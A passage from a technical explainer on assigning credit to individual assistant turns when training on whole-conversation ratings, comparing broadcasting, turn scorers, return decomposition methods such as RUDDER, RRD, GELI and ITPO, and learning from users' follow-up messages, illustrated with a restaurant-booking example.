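The sums run over all possible turns, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The baseline b can include damage from earlier turns. By turn 6, the wrong day has lowered the expected rating by 1 whether or not the assistant repairs it, so that loss cancels out. Random events after the turn average out.

Mishra and colleagues nevertheless call GRPO biased for conversations with several turns, because it subtracts the value at the start of the conversation instead of the value just before the turn. For the repair, this gives −1 − (−0.25) = −0.75, while the advantage is +0.25. This estimate is too low by 1, the loss that came before the repair. But the estimate for leaving the error is too low by the same amount, so the updates are still right on average, though noisier.

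The noise can be considerable, even in this simple example. With groups of eight conversations, 17% of groups contain no errors. Every rating in such a group equals the mean, so every turn gets zero credit and the model learns nothing from the group. Only 31% of groups contain both a repaired and an unrepaired error. If the only conversation with an error in a group ends in a repair, training penalizes the repair, and other groups must offset this.

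Equal credit can still do as well as more elaborate rules. *UserRL* (2025) trained two models with simulated users on tasks such as booking travel and persuading someone, in environments that give rewards at individual turns. With equal credit for all turns, the larger model averaged 0.565 across eight test environments. It averaged 0.554 when each turn got the discounted sum of the rewards still to come, and 0.534 when each turn got a rescaled version of its own reward. Equal credit also came first for the smaller model. The differences are small, but they give no reason to prefer the more complicated rules. Training collapsed when each turn got only its own reward without rescaling. *UserRL* attributes this to useful questions that receive no direct reward.

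Other experiments have beaten broadcasting with finer credit, among them one by Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, on search tasks.

### When broadcasting misleads

Broadcasting is right on average only if training is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from conversations its current version has just held. Developers who have user ratings often have logs from an older version instead.

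Suppose the assistant that produced the logs repaired every error the user pointed out. Each repair then has a rating of −1, and no log shows what happens when the assistant leaves an error uncorrected. Training on raw ratings makes repairs less likely and untried responses more likely. In on-policy training, the assistant would soon leave an error uncorrected, get −1.5 and learn that this is worse than repairing it. It can't learn this from more passes over the fixed logs.

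Copying only the best-rated conversations is also a form of broadcasting, because it treats every turn of a good conversation as good and discards every turn of a bad one. In the restaurant example, the conversations rated 0 contain no errors and therefore no repairs, so the assistant gets excellent examples of recording the right day but no examples of what to do after recording the wrong one.

Fresh data helps here too. *DeepSeekMath* compared two ways of training a model on its own correct answers to mathematics problems. One used answers the model generated before this training, and the other used answers from the current model as it trained. The two did about equally well at first, but the second was clearly ahead later, when the model had changed more. However, mathematics answers are easy to generate and check, while fresh user ratings take time to collect.

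### What a turn scorer learns from broadcast ratings

A developer can train a turn scorer instead of training the assistant directly on ratings. The developer labels every turn with its conversation's rating, then fits a model to predict that label from the conversation up to and including the turn. With enough data, the best prediction is the average rating of conversations that reach the same point. This is the expected rating after the turn, called Q in reinforcement learning, and the first section listed it for each turn of the booking.

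*AutoPSV* (2024) proves the equivalent result for mathematics. A model trained to score the steps of a solution based on whether the final answer is correct learns to estimate the chance that the solution will be correct.

Q describes how such conversations end, which is easily mistaken for how good the turn was. For the repair in turn 6, Q is −1. For the routine question in turn 1, it is −0.25. A developer who read these scores as marks for quality would conclude that the assistant should ask more questions and repair fewer errors. To get the credit, the developer has to subtract V, the value just before the turn:

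| Turn | Q | V | Credit, Q − V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: silently records Thursday | −1.25 | −0.25 | −1 |
| 6: apologises and rebooks | −1 | −1.25 | +0.25 |

The developer can get V by fitting a second scorer that reads the conversation only up to the user's latest message, or by averaging Q over the turns the assistant might make at that point, weighted by their probabilities. The −1.25 for turn 6 in the first section is an average of this kind.

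As a shortcut, *AutoPSV* compares the scores of consecutive steps and looks for the first large drop. In the booking example, the score drops by 1 at turn 2 and never drops again, so the method would find the faulty turn. The shortcut is less reliable in conversation because the user speaks between assistant turns. If the user announces that the dinner is cancelled, the next score drops and the assistant's next turn is wrongly identified as faulty. Scoring the conversation before and after each assistant turn avoids this.

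Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that if a learner uses the exact advantages (Q − V) of any policy as turn-level rewards, the behaviour that earns the most reward is also the best by the original measure. This guarantee doesn't hold for Q, since in their counterexample the behaviour that maximises the sum of the Q scores falls short of the best behaviour by at least a third of the full range of outcomes.

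In the booking example, suppose the assistant instead reads out the confirmation and signs off in the same message at turn 5, and the user leaves with the wrong booking and gives a rating of −1.5. From turn 5 onward, the Q scores for signing off add up to −1.5, while those for reading out the confirmation and then repairing the error add up to −1.25 − 1 = −2.25. Training on Q would therefore favour signing off, because the longer conversation counts the earlier error twice. The advantages add up to −1.5 − (−1.25) = −0.25 for signing off and 0 + 0.25 = +0.25 for the repair. They differ by 0.5, which is exactly the difference between the two ratings.

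In practice, both Q and V are estimates. If each is off by about 0.2 and the errors are independent, Q − V is off by about 0.28, which is more than the credit for the repair. The scorer also has to read the full conversation, including tool calls. A scorer that read only the turn would learn to associate apologies with low ratings, and subtracting V could not correct for the missing context.

### The price in conversations

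A simple model gives an idea of how many ratings broadcasting needs. Suppose each of the T turns adds an independent random amount with variance s² to the rating, so that the rating has a variance of Ts². A developer wants to know whether a different way of handling one of the turns changes the average rating by d. The average of n ratings has a standard error of √(Ts²/n). Setting d equal to two standard errors gives

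n = 4Ts² / d².

For a conversation of 10 turns and an effect of d = 0.1s, the developer needs 4,000 rated conversations per alternative. If users rate 1% of conversations, that takes 400,000 conversations per alternative. A rate of 1% is not especially pessimistic, since users of Meta's chatbot put hearts on 0.1% of its messages, which would amount to about 1% of ten-turn conversations.

These minimum figures assume that the developer already knows the average rating for the usual behaviour precisely. If both averages need estimating, the numbers double. Even then, a true effect of size d would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. If a bad mood makes a user mark down every turn, the turns' contributions are no longer independent, and the variance grows faster than T.

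If users could rate each turn directly, the variance would be s² and the developer would need 400 ratings. Broadcasting requires T times as many. Subtracting V removes the noise from earlier turns, and replacing the rating with Q removes the noise from later ones. Reducing this noise is the main practical reason to train a scorer, although the scorer has to learn from the same scarce ratings.

Long tasks make the problem worse. Zhang cites a software engineering agent that took about 64 turns per task. With 64 turns and the same small effect, the formula gives 25,600 rated conversations per alternative.

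Large effects take far fewer conversations to detect. Suppose restaurant ratings also vary for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 1. Recording the wrong day lowers the expected rating by 1.25. With both averages unknown, about five rated conversations with the error and five without it are enough to detect the drop. A fifth of conversations contain the error, so the developer needs 25 rated conversations, or 2,500 conversations in all, rated or not. Repairing the error raises the rating by only 0.5, and detecting that takes 32 rated conversations with a repair and 32 in which the error goes unrepaired. Each kind makes up a tenth of the total, so the developer needs 320 rated conversations, or 32,000 in all.

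A developer can use one set of conversations to study many turns at once, and a model applies what it learns from one turn to similar ones, so each new wording doesn't require another 400,000 conversations. Broadcasting is a reasonable choice for a company with millions of short, fresh conversations and errors that users clearly notice, but a poor choice for making small improvements to long conversations.

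### What theory promises

Theorists have studied whether learning from one score per run is fundamentally harder than learning from a score for every step, or only slower. Efroni and colleagues took up the problem partly because users of multi-step interfaces may become impatient and more negative if asked to rate every step. Their learner counts how often each combination of situation and action occurs in each run, then finds the scores for each combination that best reproduce the runs' total scores. Its total shortfall compared with the best possible behaviour grows with the square root of the number of runs, so the average shortfall per run halves when the number of runs quadruples.

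This guarantee holds only for a finite list of situations and actions, and it weakens as the list gets longer. For conversations, the list is practically endless. Efroni and colleagues also consider broadcasting, which uses the total score as the credit for every action in the policy gradient. They warn that the number of runs this method needs can grow exponentially with the length of a run when good behaviour is hard to find by chance.

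Jia and colleagues replace the list with a set of candidate scoring models, one of which must be correct. The learner has a fixed store of n runs, each with H steps and a total score, and picks the candidate whose step scores best add up to the totals. When it uses that candidate to predict the average total of a new policy, its error is at most on the order of

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(number of candidates) / n).

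C measures coverage as the largest factor by which the new policy takes any action in any situation more often than the stored runs do. Jia and colleagues conclude that scores for whole runs are no harder to learn from than scores for steps, apart from factors that grow polynomially with H.

The result is surprising because a wrong scorer can fit the totals perfectly by rating one step too high and another too low. Jia and colleagues rule this out by considering many runs that pass through the same situation and then diverge. An error before that point cannot cancel against an error after it in all of them.

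Different conversations rarely reach the same situation, because each one carries its whole history. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when the situation is the entire text so far, C is measured over whole runs and can be exponentially larger. Suppose a new assistant is twice as likely as the old one to make a particular choice at each of ten turns. For a conversation with all ten choices, C is already 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The theory helps only as far as a scorer can treat different conversations as the same situation, for instance by recognising that the user wants Tuesday and the form has Thursday.

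Ren and Xie (2026) show in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that, with good coverage, the number of stored runs needed grows as H⁴ with one score per run, compared with H³ with a score per step, where H is the number of steps in a run. For ten turns, the extra factor is 10, the same factor T as in the simple calculation above. They also prove that comparisons between two runs can replace numerical scores without changing how the number of runs needed grows with H, which is useful when users' rating scales differ.

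That requirement applies when the score is a sum. If a run succeeds only when every step succeeds, Ren and Xie prove that a learner may need on the order of 2^H runs, where H is the number of steps. That is about a thousand runs for ten turns and a million for twenty. Conversations with fatal turns work this way, since one failure ruins the whole conversation. However, the proof describes a worst case, where almost every stored run fails and the failures all look alike. An assistant that gets each of ten turns right 95% of the time succeeds in about 60% of conversations, so its logs contain plenty of successes to compare with the failures.

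*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that when a learner collects new runs as it learns, one score per run is almost as good as a score per step under suitable coverage conditions, but exponentially worse in some other settings.

These guarantees also require the scores to be right on average. Ren and Xie, for example, allow individual scores to be noisy but assume that they average out to the true total, or to a known function of the step rewards. Scores from users who cannot see the booking form, or who say thanks out of politeness, do not meet this condition. Their errors are all in the same direction, so collecting more scores does not cancel them out.

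## Splitting the rating into turn rewards that add up to it

Return decomposition infers turn-level rewards that add up to a conversation's rating. A model learns to score turns from many rated conversations, so a turn's reward can depend on what the assistant did. Dividing the rating equally among turns also produces rewards that add up to it, but gives an error and its repair the same reward.

The scoring rule r reads the conversation so far, sₜ, and the assistant's turn, aₜ, and outputs a number. In the most direct method, the trainer looks for the rule with the smallest average value of

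(R − Σ r(sₜ, aₜ))²,

where R is the rating and the sum runs over the assistant's turns. This is the least-squares objective. The trainer scores every turn of a conversation, adds up the scores, compares the total with the rating and adjusts the rule to shrink the gap. If the scores for the restaurant booking add up to −0.4, the total is too high by 0.6 and the squared error is 0.36.

The adjustment pushes all six scores down equally, because each has the same effect on the total. Any differences between the turns' scores have to come from other conversations, where some of the same turns appear with different ratings.

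### Two bookings with the same fault

For example, in two bookings whose first five turns are identical, the assistant records the wrong day. It gets −1 in the booking where it repairs the error and −1.5 in the one where it doesn't.

Equal division would give each of the five shared turns −0.17 in the repaired booking and −0.25 in the other. A scoring rule can't do that, because it must give the same text the same score. The five turns therefore contribute the same amount to both totals, and the 0.5 difference between the ratings must come from the last turn. This means that repairing the error is worth 0.5 more than leaving it.

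But it doesn't show how much of the loss belongs to the shared turns. The table gives three splits that fit both ratings exactly, each with zero for all the routine turns.

| Records Thursday | Repairs the error | Leaves the error | Total with repair | Total without repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | +0.5 | 0 | −1 | −1.5 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 0 | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1.5 |

The last row assigns no blame to the faulty turn. Adding thousands of faultless bookings rated 0 would not rule out this split. Whenever the assistant records the wrong day, it then either repairs the error or leaves it, so any amount of blame can be shifted between the fault and what follows without changing the total.

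A different kind of conversation can separate them. Suppose a user says Thursday by mistake, notices on hearing the confirmation, and asks for Tuesday instead. The assistant apologises and rebooks in the same words as before. It has made no error, so the user gives 0. Recording the day the user asked for scores 0, as do the routine turns, so the apology must score 0 too. Only the middle row fits. (The split into −1.5 and +0.5 from the first section measures the repair against an uncorrected error, while this one measures it against a routine turn.)

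More data therefore helps when turns recur in new combinations, and much less when the same sequences repeat. It also helps only if the rule treats the two apologies alike. A scorer that reads the whole history can distinguish an apology for the assistant's error from an apology for the user's slip. It can then score one −1 and the other 0, which makes the last row possible again. But the scorer needs that history to detect that Thursday was wrong. Shapley division would settle the tie by averaging a turn's effect over different sets of other turns, but it requires results for conversations that never took place.

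### When the placement matters

Some training methods tolerate a split that puts reward on the wrong turns. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for a learner that maximises total reward, moving reward around within a run leaves the best behaviour unchanged as long as the total stays the same.

In the booking example, such a learner credits turn 2 with its own reward plus all later rewards. Half of the faulty conversations end in a repair, so under the first row, recording Thursday receives −1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = −1.25 on average. Under the last row, it receives 0 + 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−1.5) = −1.25. The middle row also gives −1.25.

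If the trainer instead uses only a turn's own score, recording Thursday would get 0 with the last row, the same as recording Tuesday, and the assistant would never learn to stop recording Thursday. Several studies of conversation train this way. They have a model write one reply, score it, and adjust the model by that score. The guarantee does not cover these studies, so their results depend on where the scorer puts the credit.

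Adding up the later rewards is safer but brings back the noise from later turns. With an ideal split, the later rewards would average zero and the trainer could ignore them.

### Differences between predictions

RUDDER, short for "return decomposition for delayed rewards", is a method for finding such a split. Arjona-Medina and colleagues explain the idea with a workshop that repairs watches and sells them. The workshop knows the sale price but has to learn the costs of repair and delivery. If it adds the average delivery cost to each repair at the start, it expects no later costs and can decide whether repairs are profitable by averaging past repair costs.

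The method trains a network to read a run step by step and predict the final return at every step. The reward for a step is the change in the prediction. When the changes are added up, everything in between cancels:

(p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (p_T − p_{T−1}) = p_T − p₀.

If the predictions start from p₀ = 0 and the last one equals the rating, the rewards add up to the rating. With perfect predictions, the booking looks like this:

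| Turn | Predicted rating after the turn | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1: asks for the details | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2: silently records Thursday | −1.25 | −1 |
| 3 to 5: lists, books, reads out the confirmation | −1.25 | 0 each |
| 6: apologises and rebooks | −1 | +0.25 |

These rewards equal the advantages from the first section, except that turn 1's reward also includes the −0.25 that users give on average. After the fault, a repair earns +0.25 and an uncorrected error earns −0.25. Each happens half the time, so the later rewards average zero. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that, in general, the expected sum of later rewards is zero if and only if each step's expected reward equals the change in Q from the previous step, where Q is the expected return after a step.

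As with *AutoPSV*, the difference also includes the effect of anything the user did between the two assistant turns, such as cancelling the dinner. This does not skew training on average, because any reward lost this way is the same for every reply the assistant could make at that point.

A harder problem is what Arjona-Medina and colleagues call explaining away. Later steps often contain evidence of what happened earlier, so a network can predict the return correctly at the end without having recognised the cause when it occurred. In the booking, a network that never compares the form with the user's request would miss the error at turn 2. It would predict a low rating only from the user's objection and the apology, so the drop would land on turn 6, even though the rewards would still add up to −1.

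In artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned much faster than standard methods. It also improved scores on Atari games, most clearly in those where rewards come late. A developer can generate as many game runs as computing time allows, but for conversations the network has to learn accurate predictions from perhaps a few hundred ratings.

### Equal shares and random samples

Uniform redistribution divides a run's return equally among its steps. A scorer trained on these shares learns each step's average share over many conversations. In the earlier group of ten bookings, recording Thursday occurs in the two conversations rated −1 and −1.5, so its average share is −1.25/6 = −0.21. Recording Tuesday gets 0. The repair gets −0.17 and asking for the details gets −0.04, so the scorer again ranks a routine question above a useful repair. The averaged scores also need not add up to an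 individual conversation's rating.

The least-squares fit avoids these averages but takes a lot of computation. For one adjustment, the trainer has to run the scorer on every turn of a conversation, each time with the history that precedes it. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* introduced a cheaper version, RRD. It picks K of the T turns at random, adds up their scores and scales the sum by T/K to estimate the total:

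(R − (T/K) × Σ r(sₜ, aₜ))², with the sum over the K sampled turns.

The estimate is right on average, but sampling changes which split is best. Suppose the scorer gives −1 to turn 2 of the booking and 0 to the rest, and the trainer samples two turns. The third of samples that include turn 2 give an estimate of 3 × (−1) = −3, and the others give 0. The average is −1, but the average squared error is (1/3) × 4 + (2/3) × 1 = 2. If every turn instead gets −1/6, any two turns give an estimate of exactly −1 and the error is 0. The split with −1.5 for the fault and +0.5 for the repair has the largest average squared error of the three, 6.6 − 1 = 5.6.

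The RRD loss equals the least-squares loss plus the variance of the estimate across samples. So among turn scores that fit the ratings equally well, sampling favours the more even ones. With one sampled turn, the best fit to a single conversation divides the rating equally among its turns, and with all turns sampled the preference disappears. This is why *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes RRD as a bridge between the direct fit and uniform redistribution. Favouring even scores is wrong for a conversation with one bad error, where one turn should score much lower than the rest.

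### Adding the listener's face

If more than one split is consistent with the ratings, a trainer can look for evidence about individual turns. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses facial expressions as that evidence. Its method, GELI, takes its data from CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 two-person video conversations of about half an hour each. GELI treats one speaker as the assistant, and the rating is the listener's survey answer about how pleasant the conversation felt.

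An image classifier judges the listener's expression after each of the speaker's turns. The turn gets a face score of 1 if the listener looks happy and 0 otherwise. The scorer then learns from a weighted sum of two errors:

λ × (R − Σ r(sₜ, aₜ))² + (1 − λ) × (face score − r(sₜ, aₜ))².

The first term fits the rating, and the second favours splits that give more credit to turns with happy reactions. The scorer takes only the text as input, so it needs no camera after training.

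Lee and colleagues trained versions of the language model Llama 2 with different scorers, and crowd workers marked which chatbots they would want to talk to again. The workers chose the untrained model in 28% of cases. The figure was 11% after training on RRD scores alone and 26% after training on faces alone. Only GELI, which combines the two, did better than the untrained model, at 42%. The margins of error are wide, at about seven points for GELI and six for the untrained model.

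Text conversations don't include facial expressions. Even if they did, users can't react to an error they haven't noticed, so the restaurant user would have looked content at turn 2.

### Asking a language model for the split

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback*, by four of the five GELI researchers, replaces the hand-made face rule with a language model's judgment. The method, LLM-GELI, has three steps.

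OpenAI's o3-mini receives the transcript of a CANDOR conversation and its survey score. The model is prompted to give each of the speaker's utterances a positive, negative or zero value according to its contribution, so that the values add up to the score. A second version also includes written descriptions of the listener's pitch, loudness, gaze, nods and facial expressions.

Second, a small text-only scorer, built on the 406-million-parameter language model BART, is trained to predict o3-mini's values. This is necessary because a reply that an assistant writes during training has no survey score to divide, so the scorer has to estimate the reply's value from the conversation so far.

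Third, PPO trains a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using the scorer's score for each reply as that reply's reward.

The language model breaks ties with its general knowledge of conversations. Given a booking transcript that includes the form, it could detect that the user said Tuesday and put the whole −1 on turn 2, even if it had never seen a rated booking. But the prompt forces it to distribute even the part of a rating that no turn caused. If the user gave −1 because every decent restaurant was full, the turn rewards would still have to add up to −1. Small changes in the prompt can also change the values considerably, and the reliability of model judges is a separate problem.

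For the comparison, the researchers trained the small scorer on 360 conversations and held back 40 for testing. They used another 600 to train Llama 2. They ran each training only once because they lacked the computing power for more runs. They chose Llama 2 because later Llama models might have been trained on the CANDOR data, which became public in 2023.

The 300 raters came from Amazon's crowd-work platform Mechanical Turk. For each of 150 unseen points in CANDOR conversations, they read the history and eight unlabelled candidate replies in random order. They could select any number of replies for each criterion. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a reply met the criterion. It leaves out the eighth reply, which served as a reference.

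| Criterion | Untrained | RRD | Text sentiment | Faces | GELI | LLM-GELI, text | LLM-GELI, text and cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional connection | 20.7 | 2.7 | 16.7 | 12.7 | 27.0 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| Positive feelings | 22.0 | 2.0 | 15.3 | 12.7 | 25.7 | 25.3 | 23.3 |
| Social understanding | 23.7 | 2.7 | 18.0 | 13.7 | 26.0 | 24.3 | 26.3 |
| Makes one want to talk | 19.0 | 2.7 | 13.0 | 12.3 | 25.0 | 25.3 | 24.3 |
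| Interesting | 8.7 | 2.7 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 19.3 | 18.0 | 21.7 |
| Would talk to again | 16.3 | 2.3 | 11.3 | 9.3 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 21.3 |
| Specific | 86.3 | 71.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 | 84.7 | 89.3 | 89.7 |
| Makes sense | 94.3 | 69.0 | 94.0 | 90.0 | 87.0 | 93.7 | 94.7 |
| Fluent | 92.3 | 69.3 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 84.3 | 91.3 | 93.3 |

Training on RRD scores made the model much worse on every criterion. When a user mentioned that the police had issued a warning over their daughter's absences from school, the RRD-trained model answered, "Absolutely, I, totally, you, like, totally, agree with you, man."

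Lee and colleagues had already noticed that RRD's turn scores hardly varied and often settled near the mean. The variance of its scores was 0.023, compared with 0.078 for GELI. A nearly constant reward gives the model little information about which replies are better, and training may then amplify accidental differences, such as higher scores for replies containing "totally". Sampling favors even scores, which may contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, because with 160 sampled turns, about as many as an average CANDOR conversation contains, the scores distinguished happy from other reactions no better than with 32.

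Both versions of LLM-GELI improved on the untrained model, most clearly in how interesting the replies were. They did about as well as GELI on the social criteria and better on fluency and sense. The text-only version's advantage did not carry over to SODA, a set of synthetic conversations not used in training, where it scored 4.7% for emotional connection, against 6.0% for the untrained model and 7.7% for the version with cues. Each method was trained only once, so gaps of one or two points between the better methods mean little.

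### A correct sum in the wrong places

The same study also tested the scorers directly, using two measures. The sum error is the average squared gap between a conversation's survey score and the total of its turn scores. The reaction difference is the average score of turns that met with a happy face, minus the average score of the other turns.

| Scorer | Sum error | Reaction difference |
|---|---|---|
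| Same average rating for every conversation | 245 | 0 |
| Uniform redistribution | 394 | 0.008 |
| RUDDER | 286 | 0.003 |
| RRD, 32 sampled turns | 172 | 0.007 |
| RRD, 160 sampled turns | 188 | 0.008 |
| Text sentiment alone | 825 | 0.010 |
| Faces alone | 1,546 | 0.256 |
| GELI | 177 | 0.063 |
| LLM-GELI, text | 25 | −0.001 |
| LLM-GELI, text and cues | 24 | 0.012 |

The paper defines the error on the small BART-based scorer, which never sees the survey score, so the 25 is not the error of o3-mini's own splits. Those splits would be a poor test, because the prompt contained the total. The 172 for RRD is also the error of a BART-based scorer, trained by RRD. Neither figure measures the Llama 2 model that the raters judged.

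However, the two figures come from different experiments. The RRD figure repeats the 2024 result from Lee and colleagues, who trained on 500 conversations and tested on 50. The LLM-GELI figure comes from training on 360 and testing on 40. On the 100-point survey scale, a sum error of 172 means a typical miss of 13 points, and a sum error of 25 means a typical miss of 5. Always guessing the average misses by about 16.

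If the 40 test conversations varied as much as the earlier 50, the small scorer would account for about 90% of the variation in what new people reported feeling, using the text alone. The best satisfaction model for Alexa conversations accounted for about half. The improvement is large enough that both models should be tested on the same conversations, since the new ones may have been easier to predict.

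Even if we accept the low error, it doesn't show whether the rewards went to the right turns. All three splits of the booking have a sum error of zero, including the one that puts no blame on the faulty turn. The text-only LLM-GELI scorer had a very low sum error, yet it scored turns with happy reactions no higher than other turns.

The raters' choices confirm that the sum error is a poor guide. RRD and GELI had almost the same error, at 172 and 177, but raters wanted to talk to the RRD version again in 2.3% of cases and to the GELI version in 23.3%. LLM-GELI's error was a seventh of GELI's, but raters did not want to talk to its version again any more often.

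The reaction difference is also an unreliable test of placement. People smile out of politeness, and some good turns are not meant to make anyone smile. The scorer trained on faces alone has by far the largest difference because it learned to predict those reactions, yet the model trained with it gave worse replies than the untrained model. The text-only version of LLM-GELI had no reaction difference but produced good replies. Checking whether a scorer credits the right turns requires someone to label turns independently of the ratings and the training signal.

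RUDDER and uniform redistribution had larger errors than a constant guess. RUDDER's error was large because it did not learn accurate predictions from 500 conversations. This is not evidence against the theory, which applies once the predictions are accurate.

### Turn scores from a model of outcomes

*Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ITPO, a method that scores assistant turns with implicit process rewards. These rewards come from a model that learns only from which conversations turn out well. ITPO starts with two copies of a language model and keeps one fixed as a reference. It trains the other to assign the assistant's words a higher probability than the reference does in good conversations and a lower probability in bad ones.

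The score of a token is

β × log(probability under the trained copy / probability under the reference),

where β sets the scale. The token scores of one turn add up to the turn's score, and the turn scores add up to a score for the conversation. The trainer converts that total into a number between 0 and 1 and compares it with the actual outcome. No one labels a turn. If the reference gives recording Thursday a probability of 0.2 and the trained copy gives it 0.1, its score is log(0.1/0.2) = −0.69 with β = 1.

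The probabilities of all possible replies at any point sum to 1, so the trained copy can't give every reply a lower probability than the reference does. An ordinary scorer has no such constraint. After a fault in the booking example, the assistant either repairs the error or leaves it. These two options can't both have negative scores, which rules out the split that assigns all the blame to the ending.

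In the booking example, this constraint is enough to settle the tie. Suppose that the reference behaves like the usual assistant, β is 1 and the turn scores must add up to the rating plus a constant. A little algebra leaves only one solution:

| Turn | Implicit score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Records Thursday | −1.07 | −1 |
| Records Tuesday | +0.15 | +0.25 |
| Repairs the error | +0.22 | +0.25 |
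| Leaves the error | −0.28 | −0.25 |

The scores are close to the advantages because both compare a turn with what else the assistant might have done at that point. This is an ideal case, since a real model learns its probabilities from limited data.

A second version, Norm-ITPO, deals with a practical problem: the scale of the implicit scores drifts during training. It uses them only to divide the outcome, which runs from 0 to 1. The share of turn k is

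exp(scoreₖ / η) / Σ exp(scoreⱼ / η),

and its reward is that share times the outcome. A very small η gives everything to the highest-scoring turn, and a very large one gives all turns equal shares.

No turn can get a negative reward this way, and an outcome of 0 gives every turn 0. A turn gets blame only when training compares its reward with the average for other conversations. Suppose we rescale the booking ratings so that −1.5 becomes 0 and 0 becomes 1, use the advantages as turn scores and set η to 1. In the repaired booking, the faulty turn gets 0.02, the repair gets 0.08 and each routine turn gets 0.06. After subtracting the average for the same turn number over the ten bookings, these become −0.14, −0.06 and −0.07, so the faulty turn gets about twice the blame of any other. In the unrepaired booking, the worst of the ten, all six turns get 0. After the subtraction, turn 2 gets −0.17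 and turn 1 gets −0.13. The method therefore barely distinguishes between turns in the conversations where finding the fault matters most.

### Results with simulated users

Wang and colleagues tested both versions on three tasks in which a language model played the user. A maths tutor had to draw out a problem that the student revealed gradually, and was scored on the accuracy of the answer. A writing assistant had to produce the document the user had in mind, and was scored on its overlap with that document. A medical assistant had to ask about symptoms and recommend treatment, and a judge scored its diagnosis and advice. The table shows results for a small, 3-billion-parameter model trained by a method that compares each conversation with others from the same starting point.

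| Source of the turn rewards | Maths | Writing | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Random shares, equal on average | 30.0 | 37.8 | 63.2 |
| Shares chosen by a language-model judge | 28.9 | 42.3 | 66.8 |
| Implicit rewards for single tokens | 29.8 | 41.0 | 61.4 |
| ITPO | 29.1 | 44.6 | 68.4 |
| Norm-ITPO | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

Norm-ITPO also beat broadcasting on all three tasks with GRPO as the training method. Wang and colleagues report a 34% gain over broadcasting in maths, but that is on a combined score that penalises length. Accuracy rose from 29.1% to 32.5%, and much of the rest of the gain came from shorter replies. The clearest gain in quality was in writing, where even plain ITPO beat broadcasting by seven points.

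These outcomes were also more trustworthy than ratings from real users, because a program or a judge compared the result with a known answer. A failure could not be scored as a success just because the simulated user was polite.

Unlike the LLM-GELI study, this one used human labels to check which turns got the credit. Three experts read 32 conversations and agreed on the best and the worst turn in each, which gave 64 labels. Though learned only from outcomes, ITPO's scores matched 47 of the labels and Norm-ITPO's matched 48, compared with about 16 for random choices. Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched 58 just by reading the conversations. However, the experts judged the quality of the replies, and a poor reply is not always the one that lowered the outcome.

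### Turns or tokens

Implicit rewards were first used for single answers, where every token got its own reward. Wang and colleagues give three reasons for adding them up by turn in a conversation, the main one being that token rewards are noisy. In one tutoring conversation, the first reply cleared up an ambiguity. After 20 training steps it correctly had the highest turn score, and it stayed highest from then on, while the scores of individual tokens kept changing throughout. High rewards also went to words with no obvious connection to the outcome, such as "with" and "please". Finally, earlier theoretical work suggests that such fine-grained scores are more prone to overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training data.

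A person can also check rewards for turns more easily than rewards for single words. An expert can judge whether asking for the missing number was a good idea, but not whether the word "please" should get a reward of 0.03.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares training with a reward for each step, a reward for each token, and only the final outcome. Its method, iStar, learns implicit rewards from pairs of runs by training the model of outcomes to give the better run the higher total, so it needs no numerical ratings. In WebShop, a simulated shop, an assistant completed 89.1% of tasks when trained with a reward for each step, 82.0% with a reward for each token, and 76.6% with only the final outcome. Each figure comes from a single training run.

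iStar doesn't require the step rewards to carry the whole outcome. It computes one advantage for the run as a whole and another for each step, then adds the two. When Liu and colleagues merged the step rewards into the outcome before computing advantages, success in WebShop fell to 81.3%. Keeping the outcome separate also limits the damage from a badly placed split, since a step in a failed run still carries the run's negative credit.

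The gains were smaller in conversation. In SOTOPIA, two language models talk to each other, each with a private goal, and a judge gives the trained model a score from 0 to 10 for how well it reached its goal. In the hard scenarios, iStar raised the score from 7.92 to 8.06 when the trained model talked to itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. These are gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%, though Liu and colleagues describe them as 14% and 48%.

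## Reading the user's next message as a verdict on the previous turn

A rated conversation contains more feedback than its rating. The user replies to almost every assistant turn, and many of these replies are reactions. For example, a user who answers the assistant's question has presumably understood it, and one who writes "no, the other one" has rejected something. Several training methods treat each user message as evidence about the assistant turn immediately before it. They assume adjacency, meaning that a reaction concerns the latest turn rather than an earlier one. When this is true, a trainer gets separate evidence about individual turns, which the final rating alone can't provide.

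*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea in a game between real people and a language model. Both players see the same ten abstract shapes, and the person describes a few of them for the model to select, usually over several turns. After each round of games, an unmodified copy of the model labelled the person's follow-up messages as positive or negative feedback. The best version of the method then trained the model only on selections that had drawn positive feedback. Over six rounds, the model's success rate rose from 31% to 82%. The original model, redeployed in the last round, still succeeded in only 33% of games, so the improvement didn't come from people learning to give better instructions.

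The labels were mostly reliable. When the model labeled a message positive, human checkers judged it positive or neutral more than 90% of the time. Training on both positive and negative feedback gave worse results than training on positive feedback alone, probably because knowing that one selection was wrong doesn't tell the model which would have been right. Pairs of humans won every game, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the model did worse because their method doesn't assign credit over longer stretches.

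The game suits adjacency unusually well. The person sees every selection as soon as the model makes it and knows whether it is correct.

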